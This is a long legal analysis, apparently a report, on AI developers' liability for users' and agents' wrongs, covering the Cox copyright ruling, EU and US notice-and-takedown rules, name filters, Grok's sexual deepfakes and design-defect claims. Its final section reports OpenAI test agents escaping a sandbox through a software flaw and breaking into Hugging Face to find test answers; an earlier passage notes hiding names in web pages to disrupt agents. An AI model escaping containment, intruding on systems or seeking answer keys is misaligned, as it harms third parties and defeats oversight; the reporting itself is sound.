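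In California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, federal courts look for a causal link between the infringement and a financial benefit to the company, but the benefit can be a tiny share of its profits. Infringement that draws customers is enough. One flea market operator benefited from stalls selling counterfeit recordings because visitors who came for the recordings also paid for entry, parking and snacks. Napster benefited because its future revenue depended on attracting more users, and more music attracted them.

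A ruling against Meta in June 2026 extended this argument to AI. Producers of adult films allege that Meta had its employees download the films through a file-sharing network to train its models. In its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that better training data could draw users to Meta's AI products, just as more music drew them to Napster. It also cited a case against the study site Quizlet, in which another court had accepted paid subscriptions as a financial benefit. Both cases concern training models on copyrighted works, so they do not decide whether a developer benefits when a subscriber uses a chatbot to infringe. The Meta case is unusual because the alleged direct infringers are the company's own employees, whom it can control.

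A flat subscription fee probably does not count as a direct benefit from users' infringements unless the infringing material helps sell subscriptions. Few people pay $20 a month for a general-purpose chatbot to get song lyrics, which are easy to find elsewhere. A claim of direct benefit is more plausible against a video generator whose customers subscribe to make clips of Spider-Man.

Usage fees tie revenue more closely to infringement. Many developers charge businesses by the token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. If the price is $10 per million tokens and a song lyric takes 500, the developer earns half a cent from each copy. That revenue disappears when the copying stops, so the argument that worked for Cox does not apply. But the appeals court wanted evidence that customers paid more because they could infringe. Under that test, the half cent would not be enough without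 proof that the lyrics attracted customers.

Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely more on vicarious liability after *Cox* because the Supreme Court did not rule on it, though he thinks a fair reading of the opinion should make vicarious liability equally problematic for internet providers. The music publishers, however, withdrew their vicarious claim in the newer case against Anthropic. Wieduwilt, in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*, attributes the withdrawal to the Supreme Court's decision.

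### Whether companies will still act on notices

Critics of *Cox* think it rewards companies for ignoring infringement. Mass Law Blog's *Why Bother With the DMCA?* (2026) makes this complaint in its title, and CircleID's *No Safe Harbor* concludes that a provider of a dual-use service can now "just do nothing". Sotomayor warned that the ruling makes the safe harbour obsolete because internet providers no longer face a realistic risk of secondary liability, whatever they know about their users.

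Investigating 163,000 notices would cost about $3.3 million at $20 each, and a company loses revenue from every customer it disconnects. A company that used to accept these costs to reduce the risk of a billion-dollar verdict has much less reason to do so now. An AI developer would make the same calculation when deciding whether to pay staff to investigate complaints.

Cotropia and Gibson defend the ruling because it protects tools that people use for both lawful and unlawful purposes. They concede that an internet provider would not be liable even if a customer walked in and announced a plan to pirate music. But the same is true of the power company, the telephone company and the shop that sells network cables, and Cotropia and Gibson see no workable way to hold only some of these businesses responsible. The argument also applies to AI. Every large developer knows that some of its users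 infringe copyrights, so a rule based on general knowledge would make all of these developers liable.

Hosting companies still have a reason to act on notices. Ochoa points out that they can face direct and vicarious claims, which require no intent, and that the safe harbour protects them against both. Cox's warnings and suspensions also helped it in the Supreme Court, as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement. The critics' prediction is therefore most convincing for companies that only provide internet access.

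The best argument for the result in *Cox* is that an internet provider can do little about a pirate except cut off the connection, which may punish a whole family or university for one person's downloads. Even Ochoa, who prefers Sotomayor's approach, considers that penalty disproportionate. The argument applies less well to AI developers, who can refuse a single task, filter out one song or disable one tool while the customer keeps using the agent for everything else. The majority's rule nevertheless protects AI developers and internet providers equally.

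The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could define material contribution in the Copyright Act or make some of the safe harbour's conditions mandatory. For AI developers, Congress could also restore the older duty to take simple measures against specific infringements. A developer that ignored a hundred notices about the same photographs would then risk liability again, but it would not have to disconnect anyone or monitor every user.

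## Notice-and-action rules in the European Union and the United States

After *Cox*, an American company can often ignore a notice of copyright infringement without becoming liable. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act, a regulation adopted in 2022, requires every company that stores other people's content to let the public report unlawful material and to decide on each report. This procedure is called *notice-and-action*. Its American counterpart for copyright dates from 1998. Legislators designed both procedures for posts and files that users upload, so neither is well suited to a model that composes its own text.

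### What happens after a notice in the EU

Suppose the stranger accuses the plumber of theft on an internet forum instead of a supermarket noticeboard. Under the safe harbour in Article 6 of the Act, as published by the Council of the EU, the forum is not liable if it does not know that the post is illegal, or if it removes the post promptly once it knows. The knowledge condition is stricter for damages claims, where the forum must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Courts can still order a protected host to end or prevent an infringement, so the Act leaves room for injunctions like those under German disturber liability.

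The plumber can give the forum that knowledge by sending a notice. Article 16 requires hosts to accept electronic notices from anyone. Their forms must make it easy to explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location (such as a web address), and state in good faith that the notice is accurate. Senders normally also give their name and e-mail address. But a notice counts as knowledge only if it would let a diligent host recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A bare denial from the plumber might not be enough, but a court judgment against the stranger over the same accusation probably would be. The duty in the jameda case to ask a reviewer for evidence seems to go further.

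The forum must confirm that it received the notice, decide promptly and objectively, and tell the plumber the outcome and how to challenge it. If software made the decision, the forum must disclose that. A regulator can penalise a host that has no such procedure, whether or not anyone could sue the host over a particular post.

Article 8 prohibits any general obligation to monitor what users store or to look for illegal activity. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its exemption merely because it carries out voluntary checks in good faith. This EU rule only partly resolves the Good Samaritan paradox that Feng describes, because a host that finds an illegal post during a voluntary check then knows about it and has to remove it.

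Hosts that spread content to the public, which the Act calls online platforms, have further duties unless they are small businesses. Article 22 requires them to prioritize notices from trusted flaggers, which a national authority approves for their expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms. A flagger that sends too many inaccurate notices can lose this status.

Article 23 requires platforms to warn and then temporarily suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Platforms must consider the number of violations, their share of everything the user posted, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention. These criteria give odd results for agents. If a booking agent posts 20,000 hotel reviews from one account and 40 are manifestly illegal, the number of violations looks alarming, but they make up only 0.2% of the posts. The agent's intention is also hard to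 establish, and its customers may not have known what it was posting.

### Takedown in the United States

The safe harbour discussed in *Cox* is in section 512 of the American copyright statute and covers only copyright. A photographer who finds a stolen picture on a hosting service can send the service a signed notice that identifies the picture and its location. To keep its protection, the service must promptly remove the picture, and it normally tells the uploader that it has done so.

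That user can object with a counter-notice, which must state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The service then restores the picture after ten to fourteen business days unless the photographer has sued. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice or counter-notice can owe damages. The service also needs the kind of repeat-infringer policy that Cox failed to carry out properly, but it does not have to monitor its users.

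The American procedure thus encourages a service to remove material first and leave the dispute to the parties. A European host has to decide for itself whether a notice is justified, though it may also find removal safer. The American system is more predictable for hosts, but it could keep a lawful video about an election offline until after the vote.

For most other wrongs, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so an American forum could ignore the plumber's notice. Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims or content that the service helped to create, and the second exception seems to leave a chatbot's own false statements unprotected.

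American law has no general counterpart to Article 16, although a newer federal law provides one for intimate images. The plumber would have stronger rights against a forum in the EU than in the United States, where the plumber might have a better claim against a chatbot than against a forum.

### Rulings that narrow the European exemption

The EU's Court of Justice has recently made it harder for companies to qualify for the hosting exemption or to rely on it. In one case, somebody posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian online marketplace that showed a woman's photographs and telephone number and falsely offered sexual services in her name. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The woman won at first instance but lost on appeal because the court considered Russmedia a mere host, according to Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that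 an advertising website can be held responsible*.

On 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the marketplace was a *controller* of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning that it helped decide why and how the data was used. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU rules on online marketplaces liability for user content under the GDPR* (2025) explains that a controller cannot use the hosting exemption to escape its duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A marketplace must therefore look for advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them and check that the person shown is the advertiser or has consented. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that the ban on general monitoring duties does not override data protection law either.

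A critic on Verfassungsblog (2025), a German website on constitutional law, objects that the Court has replaced notice and takedown with liability from the moment of publication, and that platforms will have to monitor all public communication. That is a serious drawback, because software that screens every post for private information will also block lawful posts. But the case shows why the judges did not trust notices, since Russmedia responded about as quickly as anyone could expect and was still too late to protect the woman.

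A notice about an agent may also come too late, but the ruling would help only some victims. The GDPR protects individuals, so the plumber could rely on it, but a company that owns a hotel in Lisbon could not.

In June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided another case, about Coyote System, a French navigation service whose users warn one another of roadside police checks. According to the Court's press release, *Information society services* (2026), a provider controls its users' information, and loses the exemption, if its algorithm determines under what conditions, how and in which order of priority to pass it on.

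EFF, the American digital rights group, argues that the Court confused arranging content with controlling it. Almost every social network ranks posts by algorithm, and the Digital Services Act regulates such ranking without withdrawing the exemption. EFF also points out that the Court's adviser described Coyote as producing a new "information layer" from its users' reports, but the judgment left this out. If a court applied the judgment's broad wording to social networks, the networks might delete lawful posts to avoid liability.

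The law firm Matheson reads the ruling more narrowly in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, noting that the judges cited *YouTube and Cyando* and still allow algorithms to categorise, index and make basic recommendations. In a later case, *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, Google lost the exemption for some YouTube videos because it had learned what the creators' channels contained when it examined them before agreeing to share advertising revenue. A developer that reviews add-ons for its agent and shares the sellers' revenue could lose the exemption in the same way.

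Losing the exemption does not make a company liable, as Matheson stresses. A claimant still has to prove a wrong under national law, including fault where that law requires it. But a provider that is no longer neutral also loses the protection of Article 8, so national law may require it to monitor much more.

### Whether a chatbot or an agent is a host

The Act defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of" a user, so Feng concludes that the exemption does not directly cover a model's outputs. The argument for an exemption looks even weaker after the Coyote ruling, because choosing every word of an output surely amounts to control if choosing the order of users' reports can.

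*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) nevertheless argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores prompts and offers custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users configure and can share. It also classifies search engines as hosts because they retain queries to personalise results. The argument is convincing for custom GPTs. If a user publishes one whose instructions contain a libel against the plumber, OpenAI stores that text much as a forum stores a post. But storing a prompt does not turn the answer into the user's information, so OpenAI could be a host of what users write without being a host of what ChatGPT writes.

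On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot to receive that designation, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million. According to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, the Commission looked at what the service does and called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that works as a search engine because it can search the web in response to a prompt.

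OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. It must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Fines for violations can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Even with the designation, it is unclear whether OpenAI has to accept notices about ChatGPT's answers, because Article 16 applies to hosts and lawyers disagree about whether search engines are hosts. OpenAI could still introduce a notice procedure to help meet its duty to reduce risks.

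The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have suggested that its answers are other people's content and therefore qualify for the safe harbour. With ChatGPT labelled a search engine instead, a request for a list of election candidates probably falls under the new duties, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the duties could still cover such conversations, because OpenAI must also assess systems related to its search function, and the chat function may be one of them.

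Another chatbot could be classified differently. Before the designation, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quoted a Commission source as saying that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT, like Grok, were part of a social network.

An agent that acts on other websites resembles a host even less. When the booking agent posts a false complaint, the review site stores it at the request of the agent or its user. The hotel can send the site an Article 16 notice, which the site must treat like any other notice. This is probably the hotel's quickest remedy, and it works even if nobody knows which model wrote the complaint. But the notice doesn't cover complaints the agent later posts on other sites, and the procedure can't remedy a wrongful payment or a deleted file.

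If the agent's developer is not a host, it has neither a host's exemption nor a host's duties. It does not have to provide a notice form under the Act, but it can't cite Article 8 if a national court orders it to monitor its agents. It would have to rely on whatever limits national law sets, such as the German rule that an indirect disturber has to do only what is reasonable. Host status could therefore benefit developers more than their victims.

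### A notice with no file to delete

Even a developer that wants to act on notices will find it difficult. Part of the reason, as Lin and Guan explain in *From safe harbours to AI harbours* (2025), is that takedown assumes a stable file in a known place, whereas a model produces a new text each time and delivers it straight to one user. The plumber may never learn of the accusation, and a private answer has no public web address to put in the notice. The best substitute would be the prompt, the date and a copy of the answer. Even with these, the developer may be unable to reproduce the statement.

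There is also nothing to delete, and further training only makes a repetition less likely. Filtering the output is quicker, and OpenAI seems to have used a very simple filter for some complaints. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT described him as a convicted briber, when he had helped expose the bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented an allegation of sexual harassment. OpenAI later said one of its tools had flagged another name, David Mayer, by mistake.

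A name block stops many versions of a false statement, but it also blocks everything true about the person and everyone who shares the name. The side effects are worse with an agent, which might be unable to pay an invoice from another Brian Hood or read out a guest list that includes him. Someone could also disrupt other people's agents by hiding a blocked name in a web page for them to repeat.

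The law professor Eugene Volokh proposes a more precise rule for American libel law. An AI company notified that its program is producing a particular false statement would have to block that statement or risk liability. Most of his examples are invented quotations. In *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he extends the idea to distressing falsehoods, private facts and dangerous misinformation, such as a made-up quotation from a medical source. He argues that adding code to block the quotation after a notice should be relatively easy.

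The proposal has a sound legal basis, because a company that continues after a notice can no longer say it did not know. It would also require much less of companies than the Munich court's strict reading, under which Google would be liable for the first false statement. But it works best when a false statement is repeated in the same words. A filter for "I have stolen from my customers" will miss "the plumber admitted taking money from clients". Catching paraphrases requires software that assesses meaning, which makes mistakes.

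Those mistakes matter more when the filter examines more answers. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers a day, of which 100 repeat the accusation against the plumber. A filter catches 90 of them but also wrongly blocks one in every thousand other answers it examines. If it examines everything, it blocks about 10,000 harmless answers a day, or more than a hundred for each false accusation it catches. If it examines only the 500 answers that mention the plumber by name, it wrongly blocks less than one a day. The name is therefore more useful for triggering a closer check than as a reason to block an answer. European law would probably allow a court to order such a check, because the Court of Justice does not regard automatic blocking of identified or equivalent content as general monitoring.

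Notices about an agent's conduct are harder to turn into filters. A hotel can report that an agent posted a false complaint about dirty sheets, but the developer would have to decide whether to block that sentence, complaints about that hotel, or all reviews of hotels where the customer has not stayed. Only the last addresses the cause, and the hotel is unlikely to know enough about the agent to suggest it.

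Lin and Guan would keep the American approach of granting immunity in return for precautions, but set different conditions for data suppliers, developers and deployers. Separate conditions fit the way companies divide the work better than a single notice form does. The start-up could receive the hotel's complaint first and report to the laboratory any model fault it cannot correct.

### How often notices are wrong

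The main objection to notice rules is that they lead hosts to remove too much. A forum loses only one post if it deletes the bad review of the plumber, but it may be sued if it keeps it. The sender of a notice also has little reason to be careful if sending thousands of them costs almost nothing.

The best-known evidence on mistaken takedown requests comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They drew a random sample of 1,826 from more than 108 million copyright takedown requests sent over six months, nearly all of them to Google's web search. In 4.2% of the sample, the targeted page clearly did not contain the copyrighted work it was said to infringe, which suggests about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the whole set. Another 28.4% raised questions about their validity, for instance because the use might have been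 lawful.

The actual error rate may be lower than one in three, because many of the questionable requests may have been justified and the researchers could not settle every one from the notice alone. The data also dates from 2013 and covers search links, most of which were reported by automated systems. Still, 4.2% is a high rate for the most obvious kind of mistake, which a person would have caught by comparing the page with the work.

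Newer European research has examined deleted content rather than notices. *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by the research centre The Future of Free Speech, analysed comments deleted from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful, depending on the country and platform. Platforms and page owners may delete lawful spam and insults under their own rules, so these figures do not show how many comments were deleted because of a mistaken notice or fear of liability.

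The Digital Services Act has several procedures against wrongful removal. Under Article 17, a host must give the affected user reasons. Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint. Under Article 21, they can then take the dispute to an independent body, which normally decides within 90 days. Its decision does not bind the platform, but a platform that loses pays the fees. Platforms must also stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, and hosts must report the error rates of their automated tools.

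The European procedures address over-removal better than the American counter-notice, where a user must risk a lawsuit to get a video back. Hosting companies told Urban and her colleagues that users rarely send counter-notices. The European procedures are less burdensome for users, but they too depend on somebody caring enough about a post to defend it.

A model's output may have nobody to defend it. If OpenAI blocks a true statement about a politician after a false complaint, no author receives reasons or has six months to object. Users who ask about the politician get a worse answer, probably without noticing. A developer that accepts notices would need a substitute for these protections, such as telling users when it has withheld information because of a complaint and letting them challenge the block. It could also regularly test its filters with questions whose true answers it knows.

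The European procedures fit much better when a developer suspends an agent's user after a complaint. The user has an account, knows about the suspension and has a strong reason to contest it, particularly if a business depends on the agent. Article 17 requires hosts to explain such suspensions, and a developer that is not a host could adopt the same rule in its contracts.

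## Sexual deepfakes made with Grok

A notice can get an image removed from a website, but it doesn't change the tool that made the image. This became a serious problem in the winter of 2025–26, when users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Musk's companies ran both the tool that made these deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) and the platform that displayed them. Several governments responded, so the case offers some evidence of how legal pressure changes a model's safeguards.

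### Three million images in eleven days

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photos. According to Newswav, users could remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January.

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated in eleven days. It classified 65% of the sample as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million, including some 23,000 images of children. The figure for children is based on only about a hundred images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere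 from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH counted sexualised images, whether or not they were unlawful. Its definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that CCDH did not look at the original photos or prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some adults may have been altering pictures of themselves.

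Other counts are also very high. The *New York Times* put the number at 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly. People apparently used the feature mainly to make sexualised images in those weeks.

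X and xAI had done little to prepare. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. X had also filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without mentioning Grok, and in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

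### What made X and xAI change Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act against Grok. Some governments lifted their bans after new safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026). X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026), and X added the technical restrictions on 14 January.

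These dates can't show which pressure worked, because in the same two weeks X faced bad press, criticism from the British government and calls for app stores to remove it. But the wording of X's promise suggests that X was responding at least partly to the law. The outrage was worldwide, yet IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X said Grok would stop undressing real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal.

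Minnesota provides better evidence. On 7 May 2026 it enacted a ban on AI "nudification", which means generating a realistic "intimate part" that was not in the original image. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* puts the penalty at $500,000 per violation, as much as 16,667 subscribers would pay in a month at $30 each. xAI sued on 27 July, but the law took effect on 1 August. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI then changed Grok in the state. If xAI changed the product only in Minnesota, the law is by far the most likely reason, because people in neighbouring Wisconsin had read the same news about Grok.

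The Minnesota episode shows that xAI obeyed a specific ban with a very high penalty. A vaguer duty to take reasonable care might not have had the same effect. The change also does not prove that fewer people in Minnesota became victims, since users could switch to another tool. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Whether xAI then reversed the change is a further test of the law's effect.

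Ofcom also got X to make a change unrelated to Grok. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), accounts without a verified age could, under certain conditions, still open pornography that X was supposed to keep from children. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. In October Ofcom set aside the part of its investigation about children's access and concentrated on illegal content.

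The restrictions on Grok itself were incomplete. Engadget wrote that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after X restricted the feature on 14 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on xAI's platform. The images could have been made in January, so the finding is better evidence of poor removal than of a failed block on new images.

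xAI and X made their changes without waiting for a regulator's verdict. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but by mid-October it had not issued even provisional findings. The European Commission's investigation of X was still undecided in early December, when an EU ban on nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are a better answer than vigorous enforcement of existing ones. Faster enforcement would probably have helped, but some existing rules do not reach the tool. Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images because the UK's Online Safety Act does not cover that, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

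Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Her claim resembles a German claim for an injunction, because she wants xAI to prevent future deepfakes as well as answer for existing ones.

### Fifty nude images and two complaint forms

Two years before these events, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested how X treated complaints about AI-made nudes. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), they generated nude pictures of five fictional women and checked that the pictures resembled no real person. They posted each picture ten times, using ten new accounts. Posing as the women, they then reported 25 of the 50 posts as copyright infringement and the other 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity.

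X took about 20 hours on average, and at most 25, to remove all 25 images reported for copyright. It removed none of the others in three weeks. It temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted the removed images and took no action against the other five.

The test was small and artificial. All the invented women were young and white. The posts averaged about eight views, and X may respond differently to an image that thousands of people see. X also handled complaints in batches, so the 25 removals were not 25 separate decisions. But chance is an unlikely explanation. If the form made no difference and X picked five of the ten accounts at random, the probability of picking exactly the five reported for copyright would be 1 in 252.

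Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the law. A service that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its safe harbour, but no federal law at the time required X to remove a nude image. Copyright complaints may also have been easier to judge, because the researchers had to include a link to the original photo and a longer legal statement, whereas nobody can tell from a nude image whether the woman consented. But if X had found the other complaints hard to judge, it would normally have refused some or asked for evidence, and it did not respond at all.

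Copyright is a poor substitute for a law on intimate images. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman can't use it against a picture that someone else took. X also passes the full name and street address of anyone who files a copyright complaint to the user who posted the image, who may be the person harassing her.

### What the Take It Down Act changed

The US Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025 and immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish real or AI-made intimate images without consent, as IAPP explains. Platforms' duties began a year later. They must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies. The request must identify the image, state in good faith that it is non-consensual and include contact details, according to National Law Review.

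Since 19 May 2026, a woman in the position of the audit's invented complainants has therefore had a federal right to removal, whoever took the photo. The duty to look for copies is also an improvement, because X removed only the reported post in the researchers' preliminary tests. Li told the University of Michigan's news service that the Act might fix the platform's failure but leaves victims to search for the images and report them again on each new website (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). Repeating the audit would show whether X now meets the 48-hour deadline.

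The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. It reminded X and other large companies of the upcoming deadline, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, and then opened a website for complaints. In June the Justice Department seized the domains of websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

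The FTC has also used the Act against companies that offer tools. On 20 May 2026 it sent warnings to twelve "nudify" companies, whose software undresses people in photos. According to the letter (FTC, 2026), the Act covers services open to the public that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, or that publish or host non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. The FTC accuses the companies of giving victims no way to request the removal of images "appearing on the platform", not of making the images. A nudify site could therefore meet the removal duty by adding a request form and deleting the images people report, while still letting users create new ones.

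The same limit applies to Grok. When Grok posts an undressed picture of a woman in reply to somebody on X, she can demand its removal. If the app instead delivers the picture privately to one user, she probably doesn't know about it, and X has nothing to take down. An agent could make the image and e-mail it to everyone at her workplace without using any service the removal duty covers, because the Act exempts e-mail. The criminal ban could still apply to the user who gave the instruction.

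There is little evidence yet on whether the Act reduces abuse. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that the sharing of sexual deepfakes on three forums rose after Congress passed the Act and after MrDeepfakes, a major website for such material, shut down. But the study appeared in February 2026, before the removal duty began, so it can't show the duty's effect.

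Like other notice rules, the Act gives platforms a reason to remove too much. One expert told CyberScoop that the size of the penalties shows how strong the incentive will be to take down anything people report. Unlike the copyright statute, the Act has no counter-notice procedure.

### Whether an image generator can be a defective product

*Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that the maker of the image model should be held responsible because the alternatives fail. Victims can rarely identify the user who made an image, and that user usually can't pay. Section 230 shields the platform that displays the image. The model's maker profits from it, knows about the abuse and is best placed to prevent it.

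Their legal basis is *design defect*, a part of product liability law. In many American states, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided foreseeable harm at an acceptable cost. The three scholars consider an image generator defective if it lacks safeguards against the "easy, anonymous, and untraceable creation" of sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. A maker could block requests to undress recognisable people or make images traceable to the account that requested them. A victim who sued successfully would receive compensation or a share of the maker's profits.

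This test is close to negligence, even though product liability is known for being strict. As with the German review duty, the outcome depends on which safeguards one could reasonably expect. A maker that had installed them would normally win even if a determined user got around them.

Grok would be a relatively easy case. X restricted undressing within about two weeks, and xAI later changed Grok for Minnesota, so a safer design was evidently possible. American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof that the earlier design was defective, but if the company denies that a safer design was feasible, they may accept them as proof that it was. Victims could also point to competitors. Vergnolle cites a complaint against xAI alleging that it failed to implement "industry-standard guardrails".

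An image generator is a general-purpose tool, but its lawful uses don't by themselves rule out liability for its design. Swimwear shops, film studios and medical illustrators all have lawful reasons to show bodies. The Supreme Court protected the Betamax because it had substantial lawful uses, but that rule concerns copyright. A car maker can be liable for a badly designed fuel tank even though cars have plenty of lawful uses. Lawful uses count against requiring a safeguard only to the extent that the safeguard would prevent them.

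On CCDH's figures, a filter might block few images that weren't sexualised. Suppose it had stopped 90% of Grok's 3 million sexualised images and wrongly blocked 1% of the other 1.6 million. It would have blocked 2.7 million sexualised images and 16,000 others, a much better ratio than a filter can achieve for a rare false accusation like the one against the plumber. But CCDH's category includes lawful pictures, and a model can't determine from a photo whether the person in it has agreed. The maker could ask for proof, much as the EU's Court of Justice expects marketplaces to check who is shown in a sexual advertisement. Many users, though, would not want to hand over identity documents to edit a beach photo.

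The free speech objection is harder to answer. In its lawsuit against Minnesota, xAI calls the state's law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech" (CBS News). It also argues that the definition of "intimate part" covers parts of the body that people routinely show in public (Fortune, 2026). In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) thinks Grok's undressing feature deserves "social shunning" but still considers the law overbroad and clearly unconstitutional.

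The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies in its brief that xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones, because it has challenged the entire law. The brief argues that xAI has not come close to showing this and effectively concedes that the law has many constitutional applications. The judge who refused to suspend the law in September did not settle the question, relying mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm.

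A design-defect claim avoids part of this objection because it prohibits no category of images. The victim must prove that a missing safeguard harmed her. But the maker would learn which safeguards count as reasonable only from a verdict years later, and until then it might play it safe by refusing to generate nude paintings or pictures for breast cancer education. The First Amendment can limit damages as well as bans.

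Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues accept that product liability may not cover political deepfakes, partly because the Constitution strongly protects political speech. They hope that safeguards against sexual deepfakes will also make political ones rarer. Traceability could plausibly have this effect, since people who fake a candidate's confession would also risk being identified. But so would people who make an obvious parody of a president and have good reason to stay anonymous. Refusing to undress identifiable people would protect most victims of sexual deepfakes without creating that risk.

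## The intrusion of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had asked them to, whereas a user had requested every sexual deepfake made with Grok. Contributor liability requires a primary wrong, and it is doubtful that there was one if nobody had the intent that hacking laws require.

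### From a hacking test to a real break-in

By late June 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them without some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure their full ability. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox's only link to the outside was third-party software for installing program packages, according to the American law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

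According to OpenAI (2026), the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that software to reach the internet, and then inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they got into its internal servers by using login credentials that other people had left exposed online and exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and some other internal data. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part.

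Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but said the company could not identify the model behind it. By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and found no tampering with the models its users download. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were behind the attack.

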